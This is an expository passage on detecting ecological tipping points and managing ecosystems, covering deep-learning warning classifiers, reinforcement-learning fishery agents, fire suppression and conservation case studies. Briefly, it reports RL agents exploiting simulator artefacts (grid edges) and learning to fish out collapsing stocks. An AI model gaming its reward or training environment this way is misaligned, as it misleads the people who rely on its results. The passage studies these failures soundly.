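
Variance and autocorrelation compress a long series of measurements into two numbers. A neural network can look for subtler patterns, but it needs thousands of examples, far more than the known collapses provide. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) generated training examples by simulating random mathematical models. Near a tipping point, even complicated systems tend to behave like one of a few simple types, so the researchers hoped a network trained on simulations would recognise those types in real data.

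Their network assigns a probability to each of four outcomes: the system jumps abruptly to another state (as the shallow lake does), changes smoothly, starts to oscillate, or has no transition ahead. The training data included 500,000 series of 500 points and 200,000 series of 1,500 points, all cut off before the transition. The network correctly classified about 84 per cent of the shorter and 88 per cent of the longer simulated series held back from training.

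Bury and colleagues then tested the network on systems outside its training set. It was clearly better than variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons. On ancient climate records, it did about as well as autocorrelation. On simulated numbers of infectious people, all three methods were little better than guessing.

The real data came from Mediterranean sediments, ancient climates and a laboratory tube in which heated air begins to produce sound, not from managed fisheries or forests. Bury and colleagues chose these datasets because earlier studies had reported slowing before a known transition, so the selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings describe may affect the results. To test for false alarms in the sediment data, they used simulations based on the early part of each record. These simulations probably lacked some of the irregularities of real ecosystems that might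 set off an alarm.

A newer classifier performed badly on a type of change missing from its training data. In *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, Grohganz, Bury and colleagues (2026) trained a network only to distinguish abrupt transitions from no transition. On simulated series of up to 500 points, 86 per cent of its warnings were correct, and it detected 86 per cent of the abrupt transitions. But it classified 76 of 100 series leading to smooth transitions as abrupt. The team put this error rate at about 47 per cent for the 2021 network, which had trained on smooth transitions.

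Grohganz and colleagues added a filter that measures how closely a series resembles the network's training examples. This cut the error on smooth transitions to between 32 and 34 per cent. However, they set the filter to make both kinds of error equally often, so it also rejects about a third of genuine abrupt transitions. A manager who fears a permanent collapse might prefer a looser filter, even though it would raise more false alarms.

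On real records, the network's prediction sometimes depended on how much history it received. For the carbon record before a sudden warming about 56 million years ago, the version for long series gave a 99 per cent probability of an abrupt transition, while the version for short series gave an 87 per cent probability of no transition. The filter then classified the warming as a smooth change. However, the network consistently classified seven episodes of oxygen loss in the Mediterranean as abrupt.

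Nobody can calculate a reliable error rate from these records, because geologists do not know for certain which ancient changes crossed a tipping point. The simulated error rates help compare classifiers but do not give the chance that an alarm from a particular lake is correct. Bury and colleagues say that their network cannot predict when a transition will happen or whether the new state will be better or worse.

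### From a warning to an action

Chapman and colleagues argued in 2023 that research on tipping points increasingly neglects the question of what managers should do. They criticise a machine-learning system that, like the 2021 network, sorts transitions into four classes without suggesting how to respond. A fisheries manager has to choose a quota in tonnes, but a classifier only indicates that a collapse may be approaching. Better classification would not fix this, because two managers with the same accurate warning might need to take opposite actions if one can close a fishery tomorrow and the other has to regrow a forest.

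To get from a warning to an action, the manager first needs the probability of collapse given the alarm. This is

*p = hr / (hr + f(1 − r))*

where *r* is the share of similar ecosystems that are approaching collapse, *h* is the chance of an alarm if this one is among them, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm if it is not. With the earlier figures of 5, 80 and 20 per cent, *p* is 17 per cent. Without an alarm, the probability of collapse is about 1 per cent.

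A classifier's probability needs to be corrected for how common approaching transitions are among the ecosystems it monitors. Grohganz and colleagues trained their classifier on equal numbers of time series with and without a transition. If its output is accurate for that mixture, an output of 90 per cent corresponds to a probability of only about 32 per cent where 5 in 100 ecosystems are approaching a transition.

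If acting costs *C*, a collapse would cost *L*, and action prevents a share *e* of collapses, then acting is worthwhile when

*p > C / (eL)*

The decision threshold resembles the farmer's injury level, but it is a chance of collapse instead of a number of pests. Suppose protecting a lake costs 1 million dollars, a collapse would cost 30 million, and action after an alarm prevents 80 per cent of collapses. The manager should then act when the chance of collapse is above about 4 per cent. This means acting on an alarm, even though it is probably false, and doing nothing without one, because only an alarm raises the chance above the threshold.

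The manager must also compare this plan with acting before any alarm. Suppose immediate action would prevent 90 per cent of collapses. If the cause is slow to change, waiting for an alarm might reduce the success rate to 30 per cent. The expected costs, including the losses from collapses that still happen, are:

| Plan | Fast response: 80% success after an alarm (million dollars) | Slow response: 30% success after an alarm (million dollars) |
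|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Wait for an alarm | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| Never act | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Waiting is the cheapest plan when the response is fast, but when it is slow the manager should act now, even though this lake is unlikely to be in danger. The alarm is equally accurate in both cases. Biggs and colleagues' shoreline is an extreme example of a slow response, since restoration would have to start decades before any warning.

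These formulas treat the choice as a single decision between two options. Real managers can act a little, check again and then do more. To plan for that, they can treat the alarm as another noisy observation in a POMDP, but they would then need a model of how the ecosystem responds to different actions. Early-warning indicators were attractive partly because they didn't require such a model. In the shallow lake, for example, an alarm at an inflow of 0.073 does not show whether to cut the inflow to 0.07 or to 0.05. Chapman and colleagues suggest that model-free RL could learn the size of the response directly, and researchers have tried this by training an agent near a simulated tipping point.

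## Training a reinforcement learning agent to decide when to act

An RL agent finds its own intervention threshold by trying actions in a simulator and favoring those that lead to more reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained one agent to set fishing quotas and another to protect an ecosystem near a tipping point. They began with the fishery because mathematicians had already worked out its best policy, so they could check the agent's policy against it.

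### Building the simulator

The simulator, which RL researchers call an environment, is a program that takes an action, moves the simulated ecosystem forward one step, and returns an observation and a reward. Ecologists can often convert a model they already have into one. In a fishery, they fit the model to surveys and past catches, and the agent then trains on simulated fish, so real data influence the agent only through the model.

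The designer decides what the agent observes, which can be far less than the full state. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues simulated lake populations of walleye with 20 age classes, but their agents received only an estimate of the total weight of fish and, in some versions, the average weight of a fish. The designer also sets the range of actions, the reward and the length of an episode, which is one run of the simulator.

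A standard software interface lets the same learning program run in any environment. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used it for the fishery and the tipping point, and also published environments for wildfires and epidemics. More recently, *Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions and its Control* (2026) applied deep RL (RL with a neural network) to a simulated outbreak of a fatal deer disease.

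During training, the agent keeps adjusting its network, and the simulator starts a new episode whenever one ends. Training usually takes thousands to millions of steps.

The researcher also has to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control the learning, such as how much each update changes the network. The best values differ between environments and nobody can work them out in advance, so researchers tune them by training several agents with different settings and keeping the settings that score best. For the final test, they freeze the network, run it through new episodes and compare its average reward with that of other rules.

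Fisheries scientists already test harvest control rules in simulators, a practice called management strategy evaluation. They write a few candidate rules and see which does best. An RL program searches far more rules, including some with shapes that analysts might not think to propose.

### The actor and the critic

The fishery and tipping-point agents learned by an actor-critic method, which trains two neural networks together. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, often thousands. One network, the actor, is the policy, which takes an observation and gives an action. The other, the critic, takes an observation and an action and estimates the total reward that will follow.

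Suppose the actor sees a stock of 600 tonnes and sets a quota of 80. The critic estimates that this choice is worth 1,900 tonnes of catch in total, with each year of delay reducing the value of a catch by 5 per cent. The simulator returns 80 tonnes of fish and next year's stock, and the critic values that new position at 1,960. A better estimate for the original choice is now

*80 + 0.95 × 1,960 = 1,942*

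The critic's estimate was 42 too low, so the program adjusts the critic's numbers to raise the estimate part of the way. It then adjusts the actor towards quotas that the critic scores more highly. If the critic scores 85 tonnes above 80 for this stock, the actor's quota rises slightly. During training, the program also adds random variation to the actor's choices so that the critic is trained on quotas the actor would not otherwise set.

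The critic learns partly from its own estimates, so one overestimate can spread to others. TD3, the algorithm that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used, reduces this problem by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used a related algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

### A fishery with a known answer

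The simulated stock grew by a random amount each year, and the reward was the catch, discounted over time. For this problem, the best policy is constant escapement at half the maximum stock.

The agent had no access to the equations, but over 100 simulated fisheries its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the best policy. It also learned to stop fishing when the stock fell below the correct threshold. It left slightly more fish in the water than it should have, and its quotas were furthest from the optimum at the largest stock sizes. The simulated stock rarely grew that large, so the agent had little experience with such stocks, and its errors there barely reduced its reward.

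Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then gave the trained agent the estimated stock of Argentine hake for each year from 1986 to 2014. The real catch fell only in proportion to the shrinking stock. The agent set considerably lower quotas and would have closed the fishery as the decline continued.

This replay shows what the agent would have recommended, but not how the stock would have responded. The recorded 1990 stock is what remained after the actual catches of the 1980s. If the fleet had followed the agent's lower quotas from 1986, there would probably have been more hake in 1990 and the agent would have set a different quota. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues say they cannot know whether the stock would have recovered. Constant escapement would also have recommended closing the hake fishery, so RL was not needed to reach that advice.

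### An agent near a tipping point

The tipping-point simulator models an ecosystem under a harmful pressure, such as rising temperature. The pressure starts at 0.19 in arbitrary units and increases by a fixed amount each year unless the manager acts. The ecosystem declines only slightly until the pressure reaches about 0.215, when the healthy state disappears and the ecosystem drops to a much lower one. Recovery then requires cutting the pressure to about 0.165, which is below its starting level. Random shocks can also cause this collapse before the pressure reaches 0.215.

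The yearly reward is

*bX − cA²*

where *X* is the condition of the ecosystem, *A* is the strength of the action, and *b* and *c* are constants. The benefit is proportional to the ecosystem's condition, but doubling the action quadruples its cost.

Because the pressure changes over time, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues had no exact solution to use as a benchmark, so they compared the agent with a rule that takes the same action every year, just enough to cancel each year's deterioration. This rule keeps the pressure constant but leaves the ecosystem near its tipping point, and chance shocks eventually pushed most of the simulated ecosystems past it. The rule's action was then too weak to bring them back.

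The trained agent did nothing when the ecosystem was in very good condition. Its effort rose steeply near the tipping point and stayed high a little below it, where a strong enough response could still reverse the collapse. It did nothing again when the ecosystem's condition was close to zero. Few of its 100 ecosystems crossed the tipping point. It rescued most of those that did and abandoned only three.

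These zones follow from the reward. Each additional unit of action costs about *2cA*, so it is worthwhile to keep increasing the action until

*A = m / 2c*

where *m* is the expected increase in later rewards from one more unit. In a healthy ecosystem *m* is small, because the condition hardly depends on the pressure and a shock is unlikely to cause a collapse. Near the edge, a little more action can determine whether the ecosystem is healthy or degraded for decades, so *m* is large.

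Because the cost is squared, cutting the pressure gradually would normally be better. If we ignore the yearly deterioration, cutting it by 0.02 in a single year costs ten times as much as cutting it by 0.002 a year for ten years. The agent still made large cuts near the tipping point because the ecosystem might have collapsed during ten years of small ones.

In a collapsed ecosystem, one more unit of action achieves almost nothing unless many others follow it, so the agent has to compare the reward it would give up during a whole rescue with the reward it would gain afterwards. Suppose a healthy ecosystem is worth 1 a year more than a collapsed one, a rescue reduces the reward by 0.6 a year until it succeeds, and each year of delay reduces a reward's value by 5 per cent. A five-year rescue loses 2.7 and gains 15.5. A 20-year rescue loses 7.7 and gains 7.2, so the best policy is to give up.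 If each year of delay reduced the value by only 1 per cent, the 20-year rescue would lose 10.9 and gain 81.8, and the agent should attempt it.

The point at which an agent abandons an ecosystem depends on a discount rate that someone chose, perhaps without thinking about abandonment. The reward also gives no extra weight to preventing complete loss. A designer who wanted to protect the last remnant of an ecosystem would have to add that goal to the reward or forbid the agent to abandon it.

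The agent's inaction near zero could also be partly a training error. Well-managed ecosystems rarely get that low, so the agent may have had little recent practice there. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues reasonably attribute the behaviour to the cost of rescue, but they also note many kinks in the policy and conclude that it is not yet optimal.

The comparison with a constant rule also somewhat favours the agent. A rule that took no action in good conditions and strong action below a chosen level might have done nearly as well, and a manager could write it on one line. The agent's reward started far below the constant rule's and overtook it only by about the 200th step. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a benefit 200 years away counts for less than 0.01 per cent of what it would be worth today, so few funders would choose this policy for its financial return.

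### Four fisheries of increasing difficulty

In 2023, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues asked whether an approximate policy for a realistic model could beat the exact solution to a simple one. They trained agents in four simulated fisheries and compared them with constant escapement and constant mortality policies, each tuned on the same simulator.

| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species, close to a tipping point | RL reproduces constant escapement; constant mortality does considerably worse |
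| Three species, one caught | All the rules perform similarly |
| Three species, two caught | RL does best, then constant mortality, then constant escapement |
| As above, but one caught species' growth rate halves over 100 years | RL keeps its lead |

An episode lasted 200 years unless a species fell to 0.05, a drop of 90 to 95 per cent from its natural level. If that happened, the episode ended at once and the agent received a penalty of 100 divided by the year. The penalty was 10 points for a near-extinction in year 10 and 1 point for one in year 100. One point is equal to at least two years' catch of both species together. The agent also lost the catch from the remaining years.

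In the hardest fishery, early endings were rare under the RL policy and common under both simpler rules. They tended to come soonest under constant escapement, which also had by far the lowest average reward. Fishing below the best constant rate prevented most of the near-extinctions but gave up a considerable part of the catch (the paper gives a 15 per cent loss as an example of "considerable"). The RL policy avoided this trade-off, with a higher average reward and fewer near-extinctions than the best constant rate.

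The species that usually came close to extinction was the predator, which nobody was fishing. It eats both of the caught species, and in this model its numbers grow each year by the proportion

*0.1 × (X + 1.1Y) − 0.1*

before random variation, where *X* and *Y* are the stocks of its prey as shares of their maximum. If a manager keeps both prey at one half, the usual target for a single species, the predator grows by only 0.5 per cent a year. A run of bad years could then wipe it out. The RL policy cut the catch of both prey when the predator became scarce. In effect it was a constant escapement rule whose thresholds moved with the other species.

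The simpler rules could not respond to the predator because they used only the stock of the species being caught. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues did not test a hand-written rule that reduces fishing when predators are scarce, so some of the agent's lead may come from having data on predator numbers rather than from reinforcement learning. Every manager in the study measured all three species perfectly and could enforce its quotas exactly.

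### When RL beat the usual rules for walleye

The walleye study is a harder test, because its agents received noisy survey results. Also, in about one year in 40, 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish survived in its simulated lakes. The scores below come from the 2025 revision of the 2024 paper. They are average totals over 500 simulated runs of 1,000 years, and can be compared only within a column.

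| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Fish older than ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant rate | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Default precautionary ramp | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Optimised ramp | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| RL, stock estimate only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| RL, stock estimate and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

RL did not beat the best classical rule for total catch or steady catch, and the small differences between them are well within the variation between runs. When the objective was to catch old fish, the agent that received both measurements scored 32 per cent more than the best constant fishing rate. It fished heavily in bursts, when a large generation was roughly 8 to 15 years old. The Quantitative Fisheries Center's *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, a briefing on the project, draws the same distinction between simple and complex objectives.

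The agent that received only the stock estimate scored 93 for old fish, slightly below the constant rate. RL therefore improved on the constant rate only when the agent also received the average weight. A simple rule such as "close the lake until the average fish passes a set weight, then fish hard" might achieve much of that gain. But fisheries science has no standard rule that uses both measurements, and the agent found the strategy without anyone suggesting it. Managers could use RL to find a strategy like this and then write it down as a simpler rule.

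The scores also show that the searches were incomplete. A ramp can be set to give a constant rate at almost any stock size, so the best ramp must score at least as well as the best constant rate. But for old fish, the optimised ramp scored 89 and the constant rate scored 96. Similarly, when the objective was steady catch, the agent with two measurements could have ignored the average weight, but it scored 391, while the agent that never received the average weight scored 402. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think a larger network, longer training and averaging the weight over several years could correct this.

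Stochastic dynamic programming finds a provably optimal policy for its model, but deep RL does not guarantee one and gives no reliable signal that it has found one. In practice, researchers can only compare the agent with other policies, so how good it looks depends on how good those policies are.

### States the agent has rarely seen

The most worrying error in the 2023 study appeared in the simplest fishery. The agent correctly stopped fishing when the stock fell below the threshold, but it resumed heavy fishing at some very low stocks. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suggest that it learned this early in training, when it often drove the stock close to extinction. If a collapse is about to end the episode anyway, catching the last fish earns more than leaving them. The agent soon learned to avoid such collapses, so it rarely returned to those stock sizes and did not correct this behavior.

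The agent's error of raising the fishing rate at the lowest stocks hardly affects its average score, because a well-trained agent keeps its simulated stock out of danger. A real stock could still fall that low after a disease or a heatwave, and the agent would then recommend fishing the survivors. The researchers smoothed the policy to remove random irregularities, but the smoothed version still made the same error.

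A designer can look for such errors by starting test episodes from bad conditions instead of the usual healthy ones. Training should include those starting points too. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues similarly recommend training in a variety of situations so that the agent copes better with new ones.

Plotting the policy would reveal the same error in a fishery with one species. With three species, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues had to vary one population at a time while keeping the others within their usual ranges. This check covers the conditions the agent normally encounters and can miss a dangerous combination outside them.

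### When the real ecosystem differs from the simulator

A "model-free" agent still depends on a model of the fishery. It does not use the model's equations to plan, but it learns entirely from catches simulated with them, so a wrong growth rate would lead to poor decisions, as it would for any other manager.

Omitting something from the simulator can do more damage than getting a number wrong. In the single-species model from 2023, a stock at half its carrying capacity would grow by 0.25 a year without predators. With the predation the researchers chose, the most it can grow is about 0.01 a year. A simulator without the predators would therefore overstate the sustainable catch by a factor of about 25, and an agent could not discover this during training.

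Montealegre-Mora and colleagues varied the parameters of their hardest fishery at random, by up to 20 per cent (one standard deviation), and RL kept its advantage over constant escapement. The result therefore did not depend on one lucky choice of parameters. But they trained a new agent for each variation, so they did not test how an agent would perform in an ecosystem that differs from its simulator, which is the situation a real manager would face.

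An agent can also score well by exploiting a feature that exists only in the simulator. In the bachelor's thesis *Ecosystem Simulation for Environmental Policies using Reinforcement Learning*, Lopez Ruiz (2026) trained simulated predators and prey on a grid and tested them with 50 random seeds. The policy that best kept both populations alive relied on the edges of the grid rather than on ecological balance. Policies with more plausible hunting behaviour failed to keep both alive.

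Training across many simulated ecosystems, as Chapman and colleagues suggest, would make it harder for an agent to rely on the details of any one of them. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think fisheries will probably need this, but it takes much more computing, and someone has to choose the simulators. If none of them includes a process that matters in the real sea, the agent will still be unprepared for it.

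### Judging a policy from past records

Testing an agent on historical data before giving it any control is difficult because the records contain only the results of decisions people actually made, as the hake replay shows. Analysts can partly correct for this by giving more weight to years in which managers happened to choose what the new policy would have chosen.

Suppose a policy would close a fishery whenever the stock is at 40 per cent of its maximum, but managers closed it in only two of 100 comparable years. To estimate how the policy would have performed, the analyst has to count each of those two years 50 times, so one unusually good breeding season could change the result. If managers never closed the fishery at that level, the records contain no direct evidence of what closing it would do. In Delaware Bay, the missing evidence is about harvesting, because recent records contain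 no female harvest.

The data may also omit the managers' reasons for their choices. Perhaps the managers closed the fishery in those two years because crews had reported empty nets. The following years would then look bad, and the analyst might blame the closures for a decline that had already begun.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists further difficulties. If analysts use the same records to choose the best of many policies and to evaluate it, the result will look too good, so they should keep some data aside. Even a fair estimate applies only to the period that produced it, and the ecosystem may have changed since. A fishery that makes one decision a year has few records to divide. The 29 years of hake data would probably cover only a handful of comparable situations.

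### How much experience RL needs

The walleye agents trained for 6 million simulated years, which is more experience than any agent could get from a real lake. The training took just under two hours on one graphics processor, so computing time is not much of an obstacle for a model of this size.

The economics survey tested how well different methods learn while managing a fishery. Each method made one decision a year for 500 simulated years, and the survey repeated the test 20 times. The score is the total profit lost compared with a manager who knows the true model from the start. At the maximum sustainable catch, profit over the whole period would be about 950, so I give losses below as shares of that figure.

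| Method | Profit lost | Share of about 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the growth equation and re-plan, with prices and costs given | 14 | 1% |
| Estimate the growth equation, prices and costs, and re-plan | 15 | 2% |
| Q-learning, a simple model-free RL method | 275 | 29% |
| Fixed catch at half the maximum sustainable level | 447 | 47% |
| Largest permitted catch every year | 753 | 79% |

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated values, one for each combination of stock and catch. The table in this test had 630 entries, so 500 years were not enough to try every combination even once. The two planning methods already had the correct form of the growth equation and needed to estimate only a few numbers, which they did to within about 3 per cent on average. According to the survey, the test was designed to favour methods with this kind of knowledge. The planning methods' lead would probably shrink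 if the equation were wrong, as it usually is for a real ecosystem.

Language-model agents seem to need far less practice, though they start with a great deal of knowledge from their earlier training. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), one reached about 80 points within five attempts at a game about stocking an ecosystem, while the best human player scored 85.

Some recent work outside ecology suggests estimating the possible gain before training an agent. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) trained agents to run heating and cooling systems. In two cases with little energy storage, a near-optimal schedule was only 0.2 to 1.3 per cent better than a sensible existing rule, and an exhaustive search could establish this in minutes. Where storage made one hour's decision affect later ones, the possible gain was about ten times larger, and the agent found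 a strategy that the existing rules did not use. But when the system could measure only part of the storage, a hand-tuned rule did better than the agent.

A fish stock is also a kind of storage that managers can only partly measure, so both findings may apply to fisheries. For the simple fishery that Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used, the best policy was available without training an agent. For walleye, a well-tuned ramp matched RL on total catch, so a manager who wanted to maximize total catch would have gained more by replacing the default ramp with the tuned one than by training a network.

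## Deciding when to hold back

The agent trained near a simulated tipping point did nothing while its ecosystem was healthy, because acting would have reduced its net reward. Managers can have other reasons to hold back. Constant correction may weaken the ecosystem, and it may be worth learning more before taking an irreversible step. But ecosystems keep changing while managers wait, and some of the resulting losses are also irreversible. The evidence for both waiting and acting comes from human-run programmes and simulations.

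### The case against constant control

Holling and Meffe (1996), in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, describe a pattern in which control succeeds at first and fails later. To make an ecosystem more predictable, an agency narrows its natural range of variation. The ecosystem then loses resilience, so a disturbance that the agency can't control does more damage than before. Early success makes this worse, because the agency cuts its research and monitoring to concentrate on controlling more efficiently, while businesses and towns come to depend on the control and demand more of it. As a remedy, Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" of retaining the critical types and ranges of natural variation.

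Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, breaks the argument into separate steps that researchers can test. One starts with simplification, in which managers pick an output such as timber, measure it and control the forest to maximise it. They neglect whatever they don't measure, including things that timber production depends on. Cox quotes the political scientist James Scott's account of German foresters who planted a single species of conifer. When the hollow trees disappeared, the foresters put up boxes for the woodpeckers and owls that had nested in them, and they also raised ant colonies. These measures treated the symptoms but left the single-species planting in place.

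Cox also explains why some control is still needed. Without any, people tend to overuse a shared resource, and managing an ecosystem always involves simplifying it. Pursuing one goal can also protect the rest of the ecosystem if the goal depends on it. Much of the US Endangered Species Act relies on the hope that protecting one species will preserve its habitat. Managers therefore still have to work out which kinds of variation matter.

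### What fire suppression leaves behind

Fire suppression is an example of how removing variation can make things worse. Firefighters can put out most mild fires but not some intense ones. Putting out a fire leaves fuel for a later one, a problem known for decades. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, studied a more immediate effect. If crews put out the mild fires, the fires that still burn are mostly severe, even if the amount of fuel stays the same.

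In one simulation study, thousands of fires burned under identical weather, fuel and terrain, and only the level of suppression differed. Maximum suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity, compared with no suppression. Average severity rose by as much as it did under 102 years of climate change in the model. The largest 1 per cent of fires burned 91 per cent of the total area under maximum suppression, against 4 per cent without suppression.

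Kreider and colleagues also tried a policy they call progressive suppression, in which crews let most mild fires burn and concentrate on the more intense ones they can still stop. The table shows how quickly the yearly burned area doubled under each policy as conditions worsened.

| Policy | Doubling time as the climate dries (years) | Doubling time as fuel builds up (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum suppression | 14 | 19 |
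| No suppression | 39 | 94 |
| Progressive suppression | 44 | 133 |

Less land still burned in total under maximum suppression than under no suppression, so a town beside the forest could reasonably prefer maximum suppression for now. The results also depend on a simulation and a high-emissions climate scenario. Field data could hardly replace the simulation, because people suppress at least some fires in almost every landscape.

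Letting a mild fire burn is risky because it may become severe. Lightning started the Dragon Bravo Fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon on 4 July 2025. According to the Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026), the park superintendent decided on 6 July to confine the fire within a perimeter instead of putting it out. Managers reaffirmed the strategy on 9 and 11 July without a documented reassessment, although the fire crossed a road they had designated as a control line. Their plan did not fully cover the buildings on the rim. Between 11 and 13 July, the fire destroyed the Grand Canyon Lodge and many other structures, and it eventually burned about 59,000 hectares.

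The federal review of the Grand Canyon fire concluded that weaknesses in leadership and preparation mattered more than the weather, although the National Park Service had at first blamed a wind shift far beyond the forecasts (Montoya Bryan, 2026, *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge*). Two members of the review team have since criticised unattributed changes to the text but agree with its recommendations (Firehouse, 2026, *Report Changes Criticized by Two on Team Probing Grand Canyon Wildfire*). The fire may also have done some good. A man interviewed by Michigan Public (2025) expected most of the burned area to recover quickly and called the fire "a good tool for forest health".

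Holding back could have been reasonable on 6 July but wrong by 11 July. A rule for holding back needs a condition that ends it, and an obvious point to end it here was when the fire crossed the control line.

### When a steadier ecosystem is less safe

In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) used models of a lake, a fish stock and a grassland to test the argument for natural variation. Each model has a tipping point and an imaginary manager who tries to make conditions steadier over a few years.

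The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which stays safely clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre flows in each year. The operator of a sewage plant raises or lowers its discharge slightly to offset recent shocks. This shrinks fluctuations that last less than about six years but enlarges slower ones, and the lake stops being clear at a lower average inflow. In the fishery, a manager who evens out the catch causes the stock to collapse at a lower fishing pressure, partly because this also raises the average catch a little. On the grassland, the manager keeps the grass steady by cutting, burning or spraying woody plants, but the grass then collapses at a cattle density that it would otherwise have survived.

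Part of the explanation is what control engineers call the waterbed effect, in which reducing fluctuations at one timescale increases them at another. In a linear system, the logarithm of the variance, averaged across all frequencies, stays constant. With yearly data, fluctuations that repeat every two to four years make up the faster half of the frequencies. If a manager halves the variance at each of those frequencies, the variance at the slower ones must double, assuming the increase is spread evenly.

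Slow fluctuations are more dangerous because the ecosystem gets a run of shocks in the same direction and has little time to recover between them. Suppose again that a share *φ* of any deviation remains a year later. If successive shocks have a correlation of *ρ* instead of being independent, but are no larger, the ecosystem's variance rises by a factor of

*(1 + φρ) / (1 − φρ)*

With *φ* at 0.9 and *ρ* at 0.5, the variance is 2.6 times as large, but the variance of year-to-year changes falls by 9 per cent. A manager who judged success by annual changes would see a slight improvement while the ecosystem drifted much further from its average over decades.

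The result depends on the models' assumptions. All three models have alternative stable states, and an ecosystem without a tipping point has no such boundary to cross. The manager also smooths continuously and reduces only the fast swings. When the grassland manager instead reduced the slow swings and accepted larger fast ones, the grass stayed abundant at every cattle density tested. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited family of models and that no law as complete as the waterbed effect exists for nonlinear systems. Their work gives good reason to check what smoothing does over decades, but it doesn't show that smoothing is usually harmful.

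Smoothing also removes information. Rising variance is one of the early-warning indicators, so a manager who suppresses variance may hide the warning. The manager also has less to learn from, as when the wetland is always kept full. An RL agent rewarded for a steady catch would have a direct incentive to smooth, and it could discover the danger only if its simulator contained a tipping point and ran long enough to include the slow swings.

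### The value of waiting

Some actions are hard to reverse, such as releasing an insect to control an invasive weed. Once the insect has spread, nobody can recall it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping such a choice open has a value of its own, now usually called option value.

Suppose the release has a 60 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of causing a loss of 120, perhaps because the insect also attacks native plants. A one-year study would cost 10 and reveal which outcome to expect. The two plans are worth

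*act now = 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12*

*wait = 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50*

Acting now is worthwhile on average, but waiting is worth about four times as much because the manager can cancel a release that would go wrong. The gain from waiting rather than acting now is again the value of information minus the cost of the study.

Irreversibility matters because it keeps the possible loss large. If the manager could test the insects by releasing them, and could limit the loss to 20 by removing them after a bad result, acting now would be worth 52, slightly more than waiting.

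Waiting can also cost the manager the opportunity. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the weed will spread too far during the study for the insect to help, waiting is worth only

*0.3 × 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 8*

and acting now is better. In general, when acting now looks worthwhile on average, waiting is still better if

*(1 − p)L > qpG + c*

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the gain, *L* is the loss, *q* is the chance of losing the opportunity and *c* is the cost of waiting. The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, and the right side is what waiting is expected to cost. In the example, the two are equal when *q* is about 63 per cent.

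Real studies are rarely conclusive. If this one were right only 80 per cent of the time, waiting with no risk of losing the opportunity would be worth about 28 instead of 50, and the manager should wait only if the chance of losing it was below about 43 per cent. The example also counts a lost opportunity as zero, but if the loss means an extinction, the manager should subtract the value of the species.

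### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Sailors brought cats to Macquarie Island, far south of Tasmania, in the early 1800s and rabbits a few decades later. The rabbits numbered 130,000 by the 1970s, when Australian managers introduced the Myxoma virus and the fleas that spread it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *What happens when you remove the cats from a rabbit laden island*, the population fell to 20,000. The cats were killing seabirds, so managers set out to remove them too, and finished by 2000.

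Rabbit numbers then rose, and the rabbits stripped much of the vegetation. In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) used population records, vegetation plots and satellite images, and attributed the damage to the loss of the cats, which had been eating the rabbits. The researchers estimated that nearly 40 per cent of the island's area had changed by 2007, according to innovations-report's *While the cat's away*.

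In *Cats, Rabbits, Myxoma Virus and Vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues called the modelling behind this conclusion flawed. They saw little evidence that cats had ever controlled the rabbits and proposed a combination of causes, mainly less use of the virus, but also fewer cats, changes in the vegetation, and the climate. The original team defended its explanation with an analysis of virus releases between 1991 and 2006. The data can't cleanly separate the two causes, because the cats disappeared at about the same time as managers cut back on the virus and there was no similar island for comparison.

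The managers should have had a way to control rabbits before they removed the last cats, if Bergstrom and colleagues are right, or kept the virus programme going, if Dowding and colleagues are. Both explanations support securing rabbit control first, although a delay would have let the cats kill more seabirds. Dowding and colleagues agree that removing one pest from an island with several can cause unexpected harm. Managers later baited and hunted the rabbits, rats and mice together, and in 2014 they declared the island free of all three.

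An agent rewarded for seabirds, with no rabbits in its model, would have removed the cats without hesitation.

### The bat that ran out of time

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a tiny bat that lived only on one Australian island in the Indian Ocean. It was common in the 1980s. Surveys from the 1990s onwards tracked a steep decline, but researchers could not establish the cause. They suspected introduced ants, snakes, rats and cats, as well as disease.

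By January 2009 there were perhaps 20 bats left. Biologists urged the Australian government to capture some for breeding. The government asked a group of experts for advice and on 1 July approved an attempt. The team that went to the island in August found a single bat and failed to catch it. The last recording of its call dates from 26 August 2009, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the species extinct in 2017.

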